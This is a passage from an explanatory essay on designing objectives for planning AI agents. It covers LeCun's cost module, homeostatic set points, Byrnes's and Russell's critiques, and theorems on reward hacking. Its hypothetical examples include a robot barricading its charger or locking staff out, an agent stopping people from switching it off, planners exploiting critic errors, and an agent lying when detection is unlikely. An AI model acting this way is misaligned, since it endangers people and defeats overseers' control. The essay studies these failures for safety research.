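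LeCun's planner does not need to convert drive to reward, because it already adds up the cost of every predicted state. If drive is one of the intrinsic cost terms, the planner minimises future drive directly. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reaches the same result starting from biology. Most work on the theory has assumed an agent that learns by trial and error without a model, but the paper notes that an agent with full knowledge of its body and surroundings faces a standard problem in control theory, with drive as the cost function.

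A set point is thus a choice about the shape of a cost term, and LeCun's formula needs no change to include it. Some of the drives he suggests already have something close to a set point. For instance, a cost for excessive force can fall to zero when nothing is pressing on the robot, and the robot then has no reason to seek even less contact. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the idea to others by linking a simulated agent's drive to its partner's energy level.

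The ceiling on total reward does not carry over so easily to LeCun's sum, which counts drive at every step, so a deviation adds more cost the longer it lasts. A robot stuck at 40 per cent charge for 1,000 steps accumulates a cost of 160. If the guardrail against injuring a person is a one-off penalty of 100, a plan that injures someone to reach the charger would have the lower total. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the cost of staying at 40 per cent forever is only 0.16/(1 − 0.99) = 16, which is less than the penalty. Designers who want safety terms to outweigh bounded drives would therefore have to discount future costs, limit the length of plans or use hard constraints.

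A limit on a task's value, where one exists, fixes a weakness in LeCun's penalty scheme, in which a sufficiently valuable task can justify almost any risk of harm. If no task can be worth more than 16, a penalty of 16,000 for harm means the robot will accept a risk of at most 0.1 per cent, whatever it is carrying.

### Several needs at once

A robot with a single bounded need might still neglect everything else until it met that need. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, therefore wants agents to have several needs. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* traces this proposal to a 2017 essay. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Having several bounded goals adds to the effect, because a surplus of one thing, such as food,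 cannot make up for a shortage of another, such as water.

Squaring the deviations from each set point makes a robot prefer two small deviations to one large one with the same total. Suppose the robot regulates its charge and its motor temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It can leave one of them 0.4 from its set point and the other exactly right, or leave both 0.2 away. If the cost adds up the deviations, it is 0.4 either way, and the robot has no reason to prefer either option. If the cost adds up the squared deviations, it is 0.16 for the first option and 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for the second. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) builds the need for balance into a simulated landscape, where an agent that stays beside one rich resource lets its other needs run down.

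Pihlakas wants safety objectives to work in a similar way, as soft constraints that matter little when the deviation is small and far more as it grows. He also discusses a stricter rule from earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues, in which the agent first brings its safety objectives up to a threshold and only then considers performance. Under this rule, a large gain in task performance could not make up for a safety shortfall, whereas it can in LeCun's weighted sum.

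Keramati and Gutkin's formula allows a different interaction between needs, which may be less desirable in a robot. When m is greater than 1, one large unmet need reduces the reward for meeting others. With n = m = 2, drive is the ordinary distance from the set point. Correcting a deviation of 0.4 in charge then gives a reward of 0.4 if every other need is met, but only 0.2 if the motor temperature is also off by 0.3. In the theory, this explains why hunger weakens other motives in animals. If one of the needs were a worker's safety, a robot with a very low battery would get less reward for protecting the worker. Adding up squared deviations avoids this, because the reward for meeting each need then does not depend on the others.

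Pihlakas built eight main benchmarks to test whether agents can pursue goals of this kind. They are set in gridworlds, simple simulated environments divided into squares. In one, an agent loses points for too little or too much food or drink. Another adds gold, which the agent may collect without limit, to see whether an open-ended goal crowds out the bounded ones. Others include predators, food that stops growing back if agents eat it too fast, and a second agent that needs the same resources.

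### What happened when language models tried

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave similar problems, without the grid, to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each step, a model read the current levels and its latest rewards as text, then replied with the amounts it wanted to consume or harvest. It could see the full history of the run. Each test consisted of ten runs of 100 steps.

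| Test | What the model had to do | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without depleting the stock | GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up, then cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 |
| One need | Keep one level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent levels near 100 | GPT-4o mini ended one run 10,978 above one of the targets |
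| Two open-ended goals | Divide up to 10 units a step, with diminishing returns | Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with 1,076 units for one goal and 154 for the other |

In the two-needs test, the models lost no reward while a level stayed within 10 of its target. Random changes pushed the levels up and down. The models could raise a level by consuming, but could only wait for it to fall. In the worst published run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to 100 for the first few steps, then began consuming too much for one of them at step 8. From step 31 it raised the amount by 5 units at a time, with a few pauses, until it was consuming 325 units at step 99. The other level finished just 3 above its target. The models had waited correctly when they had only one need to manage.

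A hint to balance the two open-ended goals helped but did not end the failures. GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 units for one goal and 1,105 for the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once a model starts to behave this way, it usually does not recover.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers instead of responding to the current levels. Its training may also have added different rewards together, which often makes it best to put everything into one goal. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They also published selected failures without overall scores, so their paper does not show how common such runs were. Both models are far less capable than those of late 2026.

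These results are not strong evidence against set points in a planner like LeCun's. The test's rewards included losses for too much as well as too little, as a set point requires, but the models only read them as text and did not have to calculate the drive that each possible answer would produce before choosing one. A planner with a squared drive would do that calculation. At 10,000 units above the target, consuming another 325 would raise its cost by about 6.6 million, so it would wait. If anything, the failures support LeCun's view that an objective should be part of how the agent chooses its actions, since describing a bounded goal to these models was not enough to make them pursue it.

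Agents can learn to hit a target when trained directly to do so. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play the video game Pong for a chosen final score, not necessarily the highest. The same agent could reach various scores on request. Its input included a running total of past rewards, because the right move depends on how much reward the agent has already collected.

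### Bounded goals and unlimited effort

An agent that reliably aims at a set point may still go to extremes to reach it or stay there. For example, a set point for a robot's battery charge limits how much charge the robot seeks, but not how much work it will do to secure that charge.

Suppose the robot recharges overnight and starts each day at 80 per cent. Each night there is a 1 per cent chance that someone unplugs the charger, leaving the robot at 40 per cent in the morning. Its expected drive is 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 a day. Barricading the charger would cut the risk almost to zero. If the cost consists only of drive, the barricade is worth building, and so are a lock on the door and a backup generator. Each measure reduces expected drive by less than the one before, but the robot has a reason to take any measure that reduces it at all.

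The robot also has to rely on a meter. If the reading has a small chance of being wrong, checking it against a second meter lowers the expected drive, and checking a third lowers it further. The online essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a similar agent that has as many paperclips as it can use and obsessively counts them.

Bounding the goal makes the robot less likely to gamble. Over 1,000 days, the risk of an unplugged charger adds up to an expected cost of 1.6. Suppose that seizing control of the building's power supply would remove this risk, but had a 5 per cent chance of failing and leaving the robot with a flat battery throughout. A flat battery means a drive of 0.64 a day, so the gamble has an expected cost of 0.05 × 640 = 32, and the robot leaves the power supply alone. A robot built to deliver as many crates as possible might accept the same odds if success would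 let it deliver enough extra crates. Bounded goals therefore protect against reckless plans, but much less against extreme plans that add little cost and are likely to work.

One reply is to give the set point a tolerance band, as the BioBlue tests did. If the robot counts any charge between 70 and 90 per cent as ideal, it has no reason to correct 79 to 80. But it still has a reason to make sure the charger stays plugged in, because an unplugged charger leaves it at 40 per cent, which is 0.3 below the band. Even if drive is measured from the edge of the band, the expected drive is 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 a day, and the barricade still reduces it.

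The designers could instead put the tolerance on the expected cost and let the robot accept any plan with an expected drive below, say, 0.002 a day. The robot could then leave the charger alone, since 0.0016 is within the limit. Researchers call an agent that settles for a good enough plan a satisficer. But the barricade also meets the limit, and the rule doesn't rank doing nothing above it. If the chance of an unplugged charger rose to 2 per cent, the robot would have to act, and locking the staff out would be as acceptable as asking them to be careful. The essay on satisficers also argues that an agent able to modify itself could meet its target by turning into a maximiser.

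A cost on effort would break such ties in favour of doing less. Pihlakas includes "laziness" among the traits that should keep an agent to its task and reduce its side effects. Suppose building the barricade has an effort cost of 0.05. The table shows what the barricade is worth if it removes the whole risk and the robot discounts each later day by γ.

| Chance of unplugging per night | Discount factor per day | Value of the barricade | Does the robot build it? |
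|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.016 | No |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.32 | Yes |

The effort cost works in the middle row only because the robot discounts the future so heavily. At γ = 0.9, an event 30 days away gets about 4 per cent of its full weight, and that includes an injury to a person if the same discount applies to the whole cost. Raising the effort cost to 0.2 would stop the barricade in the first row without such heavy discounting, but it would not stop the one in the last row. Like the penalties in LeCun's sum, a fixed effort cost works only while the gain stays below it.

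Having several needs helps while they compete for the robot's time. If it has crates to deliver and a motor to cool, it can put off building the barricade. But at three in the morning, when every crate is delivered and every motor is cool, no other task delays the barricade. Nobody is there to be upset, so the distress term would count against building it only if the robot predicted how the staff would feel the next day.

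A more promising design combines these replies. The robot would choose the plan that takes the least effort among those that keep expected drive within a limit. When the charger is safe enough, the robot would do nothing, and it would have no reason to add a second lock. This would prevent much of the runaway effort in the example, provided the limit was loose enough for modest plans to meet it. However, effort is a poor measure of harm. Sliding a bolt across the door takes less energy than finding a supervisor and asking for help. Sending a message that tells another machine to guard the charger takes even less, and that machine may have no laziness term. To rule out such plans, the designers would have to penalize a plan's effects on other people, including the effects of anything other machines do on the robot's behalf.

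## The case that safe drives are possible but nobody yet knows how to write them

A cost term that penalises a plan's effects on other people must detect those effects and give them enough weight. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, believes such terms are possible because humans have something like them, but he thinks nobody can yet write one for a machine.

Byrnes agrees with much of LeCun's picture. He expects future AI to resemble the brain, with a learned world model, a learned critic and a small fixed part that determines what counts as good or bad. In people, the fixed part consists of innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry, and somehow also leads most people to care about others. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that a fixed reward function need not produce a ruthless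 agent. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, adds evidence that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and nearby regions can produce innate social reactions in rodents.

He doesn't think these drives are hopelessly complicated. In the discussion below his 2023 critique, *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he guessed that human innate drives would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand. Only a fraction of those would matter for AI, but nobody knows what the lines are. He also admits that the human example is weak evidence about machines. Besides the right drives, becoming a kind adult may require a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed, none of which developers could easily give an AI.

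LeCun expects engineers to find good guardrails by trial and error as the technology develops. Byrnes wants researchers to work out the drives before the rest of the technology. If the drives take the longest, researchers could publish a way to build capable, selfish agents years before anyone knows how to build kind ones.

### What hunger, pain and curiosity give an agent reason to do

Byrnes worries about three of the drives LeCun suggests for robots because of instrumental convergence. If the warehouse robot has a hunger term and predicts that the staff might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them, and a stronger reason to find a way to recharge without asking. A pain term gives it a reason to gain power over anyone who might damage it or fail to repair it. A curiosity term gives it a reason to get away from people who no longer provide anything new.

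A set point can limit what the robot seeks from the hunger and pain terms, but curiosity is harder to bound. Suppose the robot earns 1 unit for its first visit to a room, and each later visit earns half as much as the one before. One room can never yield more than 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units, so a warehouse with ten rooms can yield at most 20. Once the robot has earned nearly all of that, it can earn much more only by leaving the warehouse.

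In the 2023 critique, Byrnes considers two replies. The first is that designers could delete all three terms, but Byrnes thinks that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. The second is that people could treat their AI systems well, since human employees also feel hunger, pain and curiosity and are often excellent colleagues. Byrnes answers that employees also have other drives, including friendship and a wish to follow norms, and that a person without these drives may repay kindness only while it is useful.

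A robot with a hunger term would not necessarily try to escape. In a weighted sum, a strong enough concern for people could outweigh all three incentives, much as a penalty for harm outweighed the coffee robot's reason to press the button. The argument therefore depends on whether designers can write that concern into the cost.

### A frozen score for joy and praise

LeCun's 2022 paper describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would turn them into code. In his reconstruction, a robot moves around at random and records video with sound. Paid annotators score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, and engineers combine the scores into a weighted average, with a negative weight on the pain score. The engineers train a neural network to predict this average for new frames, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes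 calls this network the Prosociality Score Model.

He then imagines an agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they are delirious and thank it for leaving the drip on. The table's scores for this scenario are his, but the ordinary shift and the equal weights were added for illustration.

| Question | Weight | Ordinary shift | Drugged ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot interacting with people? | +1 | 5 | 10 |
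| Are people nearby feeling joy? | +1 | 4 | 10 |
| Is the robot in people's company? | +1 | 7 | 10 |
| Is someone praising the robot? | +1 | 1 | 10 |
| Is someone in pain? | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | 40 |

Byrnes offers the ward as one of countless possible edge cases and does not predict that an agent would build it. He points out that he isn't trying to get heroin either, though it would presumably feel very good. But people who have never taken heroin have never received the reward that would train them to want it. LeCun's planner has less of this protection because it can evaluate states it has only imagined, so it could assign the ward a low intrinsic cost without ever having encountered one.

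One commenter proposed a better target: predicting how people would judge an outcome if someone described it to them fully, without pressure, before the agent acted. Most people would reject the ward if it were described to them this way. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's proposal is easy to improve, but he wants a strong reason to believe that the resulting agent would not turn on people, and he knows of no proposal, including his own, that provides one.

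The ward is also a less convincing example than it was in 2023. Current AI models that interpret video would very probably recognise captivity and drugs, so a designer could score the scene with one of them instead of a network trained on five questions. This would catch many of the failures that people can describe in advance. Byrnes's more general objection is that a planner looking for a low cost may find failures that nobody has described.

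### Two learned parts and a search for their mistakes

A learned component can give bad answers on inputs unlike its training examples. In Byrnes's reconstruction, this can happen in both the frozen classifier and the critic. The classifier has to extend the annotators' scores to scenes they never saw, and the critic has to extend past intrinsic costs to plans the agent has never tried. Perfecting either one would leave the other's errors in place. Researchers often call the classifier's failure an outer alignment problem, because the cost does not match what the designers intended. They often call the critic's failure an inner alignment problem, because the agent's expectations do not match the cost.

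The agent's own search makes both problems worse. The 2023 critique illustrates this with an agent that gets high scores from films of happy people because they set off the classifier by mistake. The agent starts to make its own films, and while adjusting the settings in a video editor, it discovers a strange texture that earns an extremely high score. It now has a reason to play that film in a loop. The loop is harmless until someone wants to switch the film off, because the agent then has a reason to stop them.

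In the critic's case, the agent searches over plans. Suppose the critic badly underestimates the cost of one plan in 10,000. A robot that tried plans at random would rarely come across such a mistake. A planner that compares 10,000 independent candidates has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and it may well choose that plan because the mistake lowers its estimated cost. An agent able to invent new technology would have far more unfamiliar plans to compare. Byrnes notes that a plan that exploits the critic's mistake would look like a brilliant idea to the agent.

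One remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but the simplest versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research, which is much of what people want from it. Another remedy would be to inspect the trained critic to see which outcomes it favours. Byrnes thinks that if researchers could do this reliably, they would not need a perfect intrinsic cost.

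A commenter objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the classifier's errors but would not eliminate them, and that it makes labelling harder. A latent state may encode how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as the scene itself. Suppose a worker is physically comfortable but miserable. An annotator might want a low cost when the agent attends to the comfort and a high cost when it attends to the misery, but cannot read the latent state.

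### Leventov's modified architecture

Roman Leventov, another writer on AI safety, replied in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) that designers might repair LeCun's architecture by adding to it. H-JEPA is the hierarchical version of LeCun's design, which plans at several levels of detail. Leventov was less troubled than Byrnes by an agent with mixed motives, because people have them too and a completely obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

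His main addition is an "Altruism Controller", which would record how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to the agent's choices at each level of planning. Saving power may reasonably dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, but the effect on people should normally matter more when it plans a whole day. If self-interested terms influenced a plan unusually strongly, or if the situation was entirely new, the controller would pass the decision to a higher level or have the configurator set up the planner again.

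Suppose self-interested terms usually account for 20 per cent of the differences in cost between the robot's possible day plans. A plan to spend the afternoon guarding its charger might raise this to 90 per cent, and the controller would intervene. This could catch some of the hunger, pain and curiosity problems, but it would do little about the drugged ward, where the social terms drive the plan and the controller would record it as exceptionally altruistic.

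To address errors in the scoring, Leventov proposed adding more trainable components to the critic, each of which would check whether a plan meets human standards in a field such as ethics, psychology, game theory or the philosophy of science. He acknowledged that people disagree about these fields and that the work might need a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he was not sure that a network could learn such disciplines by imitation. He also accepted that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter the controller or the supposedly immutable cost.

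To set disagreement aside, Byrnes imagined that only one person's opinion matters and that she is sure she knows what good philosophy or good physics looks like in a plan. He wrote that he would still have no idea what code to write, "Not even vaguely." Later that month, Leventov responded with a more detailed design, in which the planner learns from plans written by a language-model agent that consults approved textbooks. It doesn't need LeCun's cost module, but the hard part becomes building a trustworthy language-model agent, which the design assumes already exists.

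### Sympathy that reaches beyond what the agent can see

Since 2023, Byrnes has tried to work out how to code safe drives by studying the innate drives behind human social behaviour. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) begins with a problem that an engineer would also face. Genes can specify circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but people learn nearly everything they know about the world during their lives, and the brain stores that knowledge in unlabelled patterns. An innate drive can respond to the thought of a friend in pain only if something connects the drive to the learned pattern that represents it. Byrnes proposes that crude innate detectors, such as those for faces, train other circuits to recognise when a person is thinking about someone else, even someone who is absent.

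He needs this last step because a drive that responds only to what is visible is easy to defeat. In an example from *Social drives 1* (2025), if seeing a large spider is unpleasant but knowing that one is nearby is not, a person can feel better by closing their eyes. The drive therefore has to respond to beliefs as well as sights. The warehouse robot could exploit the same weakness by approaching people from behind to avoid seeing their faces. Computing the distress term from the robot's full estimate of the situation, including what its camera cannot see, would make this harder.

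Byrnes suspects that a single circuit in the hypothalamus produces four kinds of social reward. Which one a person feels depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
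| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Neuroscientists have not yet identified this hypothesized circuit. For AI, Byrnes would keep the two rewards for friends and try to leave out the two for enemies, but an agent may need some capacity for an emotion to understand it in others.

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. It gives people a reason to relieve suffering, but also a reason not to notice it. They can look away, convince themselves that the sufferer is fine, or come to see the sufferer as unimportant or as an enemy. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering than that they avoid it. Sympathy also favours making people happy against their will, for instance by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. He expects that a powerful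 agent with no other social drive would end up putting people on heroin drips.

### Two agents that share food

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, tests a simple version of sympathy. Their first task draws on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to a neighbour through a mesh. A simulated agent, the possessor, has food, while its partner has none and cannot act. Each has an energy level that is either high or low. At each step the possessor either eats the food, which makes its own energy high, or passes it, which makes its partner's energy high. At any step when an agent gets no food, its energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping from high to low. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

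The researchers compared a possessor that could observe its partner's energy with one whose own drive included its partner's need. They wrote the coupled drive as

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They also tested a possessor with both features and one with neither.

Low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. If the possessor has high energy and passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without coupling, nothing offsets this increase, so seeing that the partner is starving makes no difference. With coupling, feeding a partner with low energy reduces the possessor's drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, which is five times the expected increase.

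The trained agents behaved accordingly. Possessors that only observed their partners rarely kept them alive for long, while coupled possessors often passed food. Coupled possessors that could not observe their partners fed them more or less indiscriminately, and those that could observe them passed food more selectively, when their partners needed it.

In a second task, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-square corridor and carry it to its partner at the other. Energy was now a continuous quantity with a set point of 0 and fell by 0.003 per step. The run ended if either agent's energy moved more than 1 unit from the set point. Yoshida and Man also removed the possessor's direct access to its partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed function computed from its energy. The possessor learned to read expressions by practising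 on its own, then applied the same decoder to its partner. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived over 20 trials. Where there are two figures, they are for two ways of presenting the expression to the possessor.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its partner's need | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Has its partner's need in its own drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
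| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so possessors that only observed their partners were essentially letting them starve. Coupling increased survival at least sixfold with a trained decoder. It also helped with an untrained decoder that gave arbitrary readings, though those results varied widely. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and could not fully explain it. Coupled agents also helped each other in a third task, where both could move around an open field and an agent that ran too low on energy could not move until the other fed it.

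This means that in LeCun's design, even a world model that predicts a worker's distress perfectly will not protect the worker unless the cost includes a term for distress. The experiment provides much less evidence about how to write that term. The researchers put the partner's need into the drive by hand and chose its weight. Both agents had the same function linking energy to expression, so the possessor could learn to read its partner by studying itself. A robot has no fear of its own, so it cannot learn what a frightened face means in this way. The partner also could not fake an expression, and the possessor could change the partner's expression only by feeding it.

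Coupling to a set point avoids one feature of the drugged ward, because the possessor gains nothing by pushing its partner's energy above the ideal level. But in the first two tasks the partner is shut in, and as long as it was well fed, this drive would give the possessor no reason to open the cage even if it could.

### Approval, pride and getting caught

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward supplies the missing respect for what other people want. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes it as the pleasure people feel when friends and people they admire think well of them, and the discomfort they feel when those people disapprove. People also feel it when they imagine being seen, and he believes this grows into pride, a self-image and a wish to be honest and helpful. Sympathy might favour drugging an unhappy friend, but most people would be ashamed to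 do it.

The same reward can make people flatter, hide mistakes and chase status. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) points out that a penalty for lying, which an engineer might add to prevent this, applies only when the reward function detects the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught. The agent weighs any finite penalty by the chance of incurring it, and here that chance shrinks as the agent gets better at lying.

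Byrnes worries that human honesty may depend on the risk of being caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A machine far more capable than the people around it might face no real risk of being caught, and then nothing would stop it from lying. His 2026 notes present this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist points out that people try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, whose approval they cannot win by manipulation. Byrnes also dislikes being dishonest even when the other person would hardly care, and he doesn't mind annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

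Simply rewarding an agent for people's approval is probably the wrong way to make it honest, because people approve of answers that sound honest, and sounding honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes prefers to start with an innate dislike of confusion and an innate pleasure in understanding. An agent with these drives might come to admire people who explain things clearly, then take pride in doing the same. He compares this to his own temperament and admits that the route is convoluted. The pessimist also doubts that pride can last without occasional real disapproval, which raises a dilemma about whether to keep updating an agent's innate reactions after training.

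Byrnes would use such an agent to study the dangers of more powerful AI and tell people what it found, even when they did not want to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is still his favourite because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Whom the drives cover and which of them wins

Human sympathy does not extend to everyone, and it sometimes extends to objects. People have ignored the suffering of slaves and worried about the feelings of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks that sympathy starts with innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, and that culture and self-interest then widen or narrow it. An agent with a similar drive might end up as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or might spend resources that people need on dolls. Engineers can already build good detectors for human speech and faces, which would give them an advantage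 over evolution. Byrnes leans towards tuning an agent to care about people specifically, and relying on people's concern for animals to protect animals.

Byrnes is less sure how to stop an agent's wish for a particular outcome from crowding out honesty and respect. An agent that wanted everyone to feel bliss and also wanted to follow social norms could change the norms a little each year, until nobody objected to being put on a bliss-inducing drip. The optimist in his notes replies that an agent with foresight would notice what it was doing, and that its respect for people would count against the whole plan as well as each step. Byrnes now thinks the problem can be solved in principle, though an agent could still fail this way in practice.

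His reason is that the strength of sympathy can vary. Overwhelmingly strong sympathy makes the agent force bliss on people, while vanishingly weak sympathy has no effect. He argues that some strength in between should influence the agent without overriding its other motives. He does not know what that strength is, and it may change as the agent's reach grows. Suppose telling a lie lowers an agent's pride by 10 and makes each person who believes it happier by 0.4. With twenty listeners the gain is 8, so the agent tells the truth. With a million listeners the gain is 400,000, and the agent lies unless its loss of pride also grows with the number of people it deceives.

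## The case that any fixed objective fails once the agent is capable enough

Byrnes thinks safe drives exist and that researchers may eventually learn to write them. Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun about the coffee robot in 2019, objects to giving a machine any fixed objective. Other researchers have since proved theorems that support parts of his objection, though LeCun's design meets only some of the theorems' assumptions.

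### Russell's argument

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. One of Russell's examples is a planner that searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions, as LeCun's agent does. The standard model suits route-finding and board games, where people can state the whole objective. Russell sees very little chance that they can state it completely and correctly in the wider world. An imperfectly described objective and a highly competent machine are enough for catastrophe, even without malice, as with the coffee robot.

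An imperfect objective can produce very bad results, as Russell (2014) explains in *Of myths and moonshine*. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimise delivery time, with no term for noise, will run its motor as loudly as speed requires.

### What happens to the things a cost leaves out

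*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such omissions must do harm. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot has a fixed objective that counts only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot can use any method that eventually brings its score as close as possible to the best available.

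Suppose a warehouse robot divides 12 units of floor space among storage, charging stations and walkways for staff. The value of each use is the square root of its space, so the first unit adds more value than the tenth. The robot's cost includes storage and charging but not walkways. The table shows value, which is cost with the sign reversed.

| Storage | Charging | Walkways | Value the robot counts | Value to people |
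|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The robot's first changes improve the warehouse. Once it passes the even layout, every further change makes things worse for people, but its score keeps rising until the staff have nowhere to walk.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers the bottom row. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. The proof is that if any walkway remained, turning a little of it into storage would raise the robot's score, so the robot would not have settled on that state.

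This need not be a disaster, and here people end up only slightly worse off than at the start. But the second theorem shows that optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes well-being below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last, and an attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. If value in the warehouse followed the logarithm of space instead of its square root, each halving of the walkways would reduce value by 0.69, while all the extra storage and charging could never add more than 0.81 to the value of the even layout.

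The researchers also simulated a system that recommends online content. People valued advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective included only two of these. Whichever two the researchers chose, the total value to people eventually fell below its starting level.

LeCun's agent could avoid this result in several ways. One is to use a cost with a set point, because the theorems assume that the robot always gains from more of whatever it counts. A robot that aimed for exactly 4 units of storage and 4 of charging would stop at the best layout. The online essay *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* similarly argues that Russell's 2014 claim is less obviously true when variables only have to reach plausible values. But as its title indicates, minimising variance can also be dangerous. An agent that minimises a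 squared drive has a reason to suppress variation, like the robot that barricaded its charger, so the storage robot might fence off the shelves to stop anyone from moving them.

A broad cost term could also cover things that nobody thought to list. If LeCun's distress term rises when staff cannot get past the shelves, the cost accounts for blocked walkways without listing them. This is probably his best reply to the theorem, but the term would have to detect distress from every such cause. Finally, a planner that plans only a few steps ahead may never get past the third row of the table, though this protection weakens as the planner improves.

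An objective can also fail when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that receives a large reward for reaching its goal and a small reward for a step towards it. Suppose the robot earns 100 for delivering a crate but then waits about 1,000 steps for the next order, so it averages about 0.1 per step. If it also earns 5 per step for holding a crate, it does best by never putting the crate down. LeCun's design carries some risk of this error because the configurator can add cost terms for subgoals, which are only means to the agent's goal.

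### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. With J₁ for the expected total of the true reward and J₂ for that of the proxy, this means that two policies π and π′ exist for which

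J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, though the second outcome is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it as it is.

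Once the robot is allowed to act at random, a worse policy can score higher on the proxy. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, so its true reward and proxy score are both 1. Another cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time, so its true reward is 1.9 but its proxy score is only 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can choose from every randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the proxy and the true reward use different weights, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and a randomised policy can make any such shift. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal policies does not help, because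 small shifts remain possible. But if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem covers a finite number of states and actions, whereas LeCun's planner chooses continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. Continuous choices also allow small shifts of the same kind, so the result is still a reason for caution. A robot limited to a hundred approved manoeuvres could in principle have an imperfect but unhackable cost, but there is no such assurance for a robot that composes its own movements.

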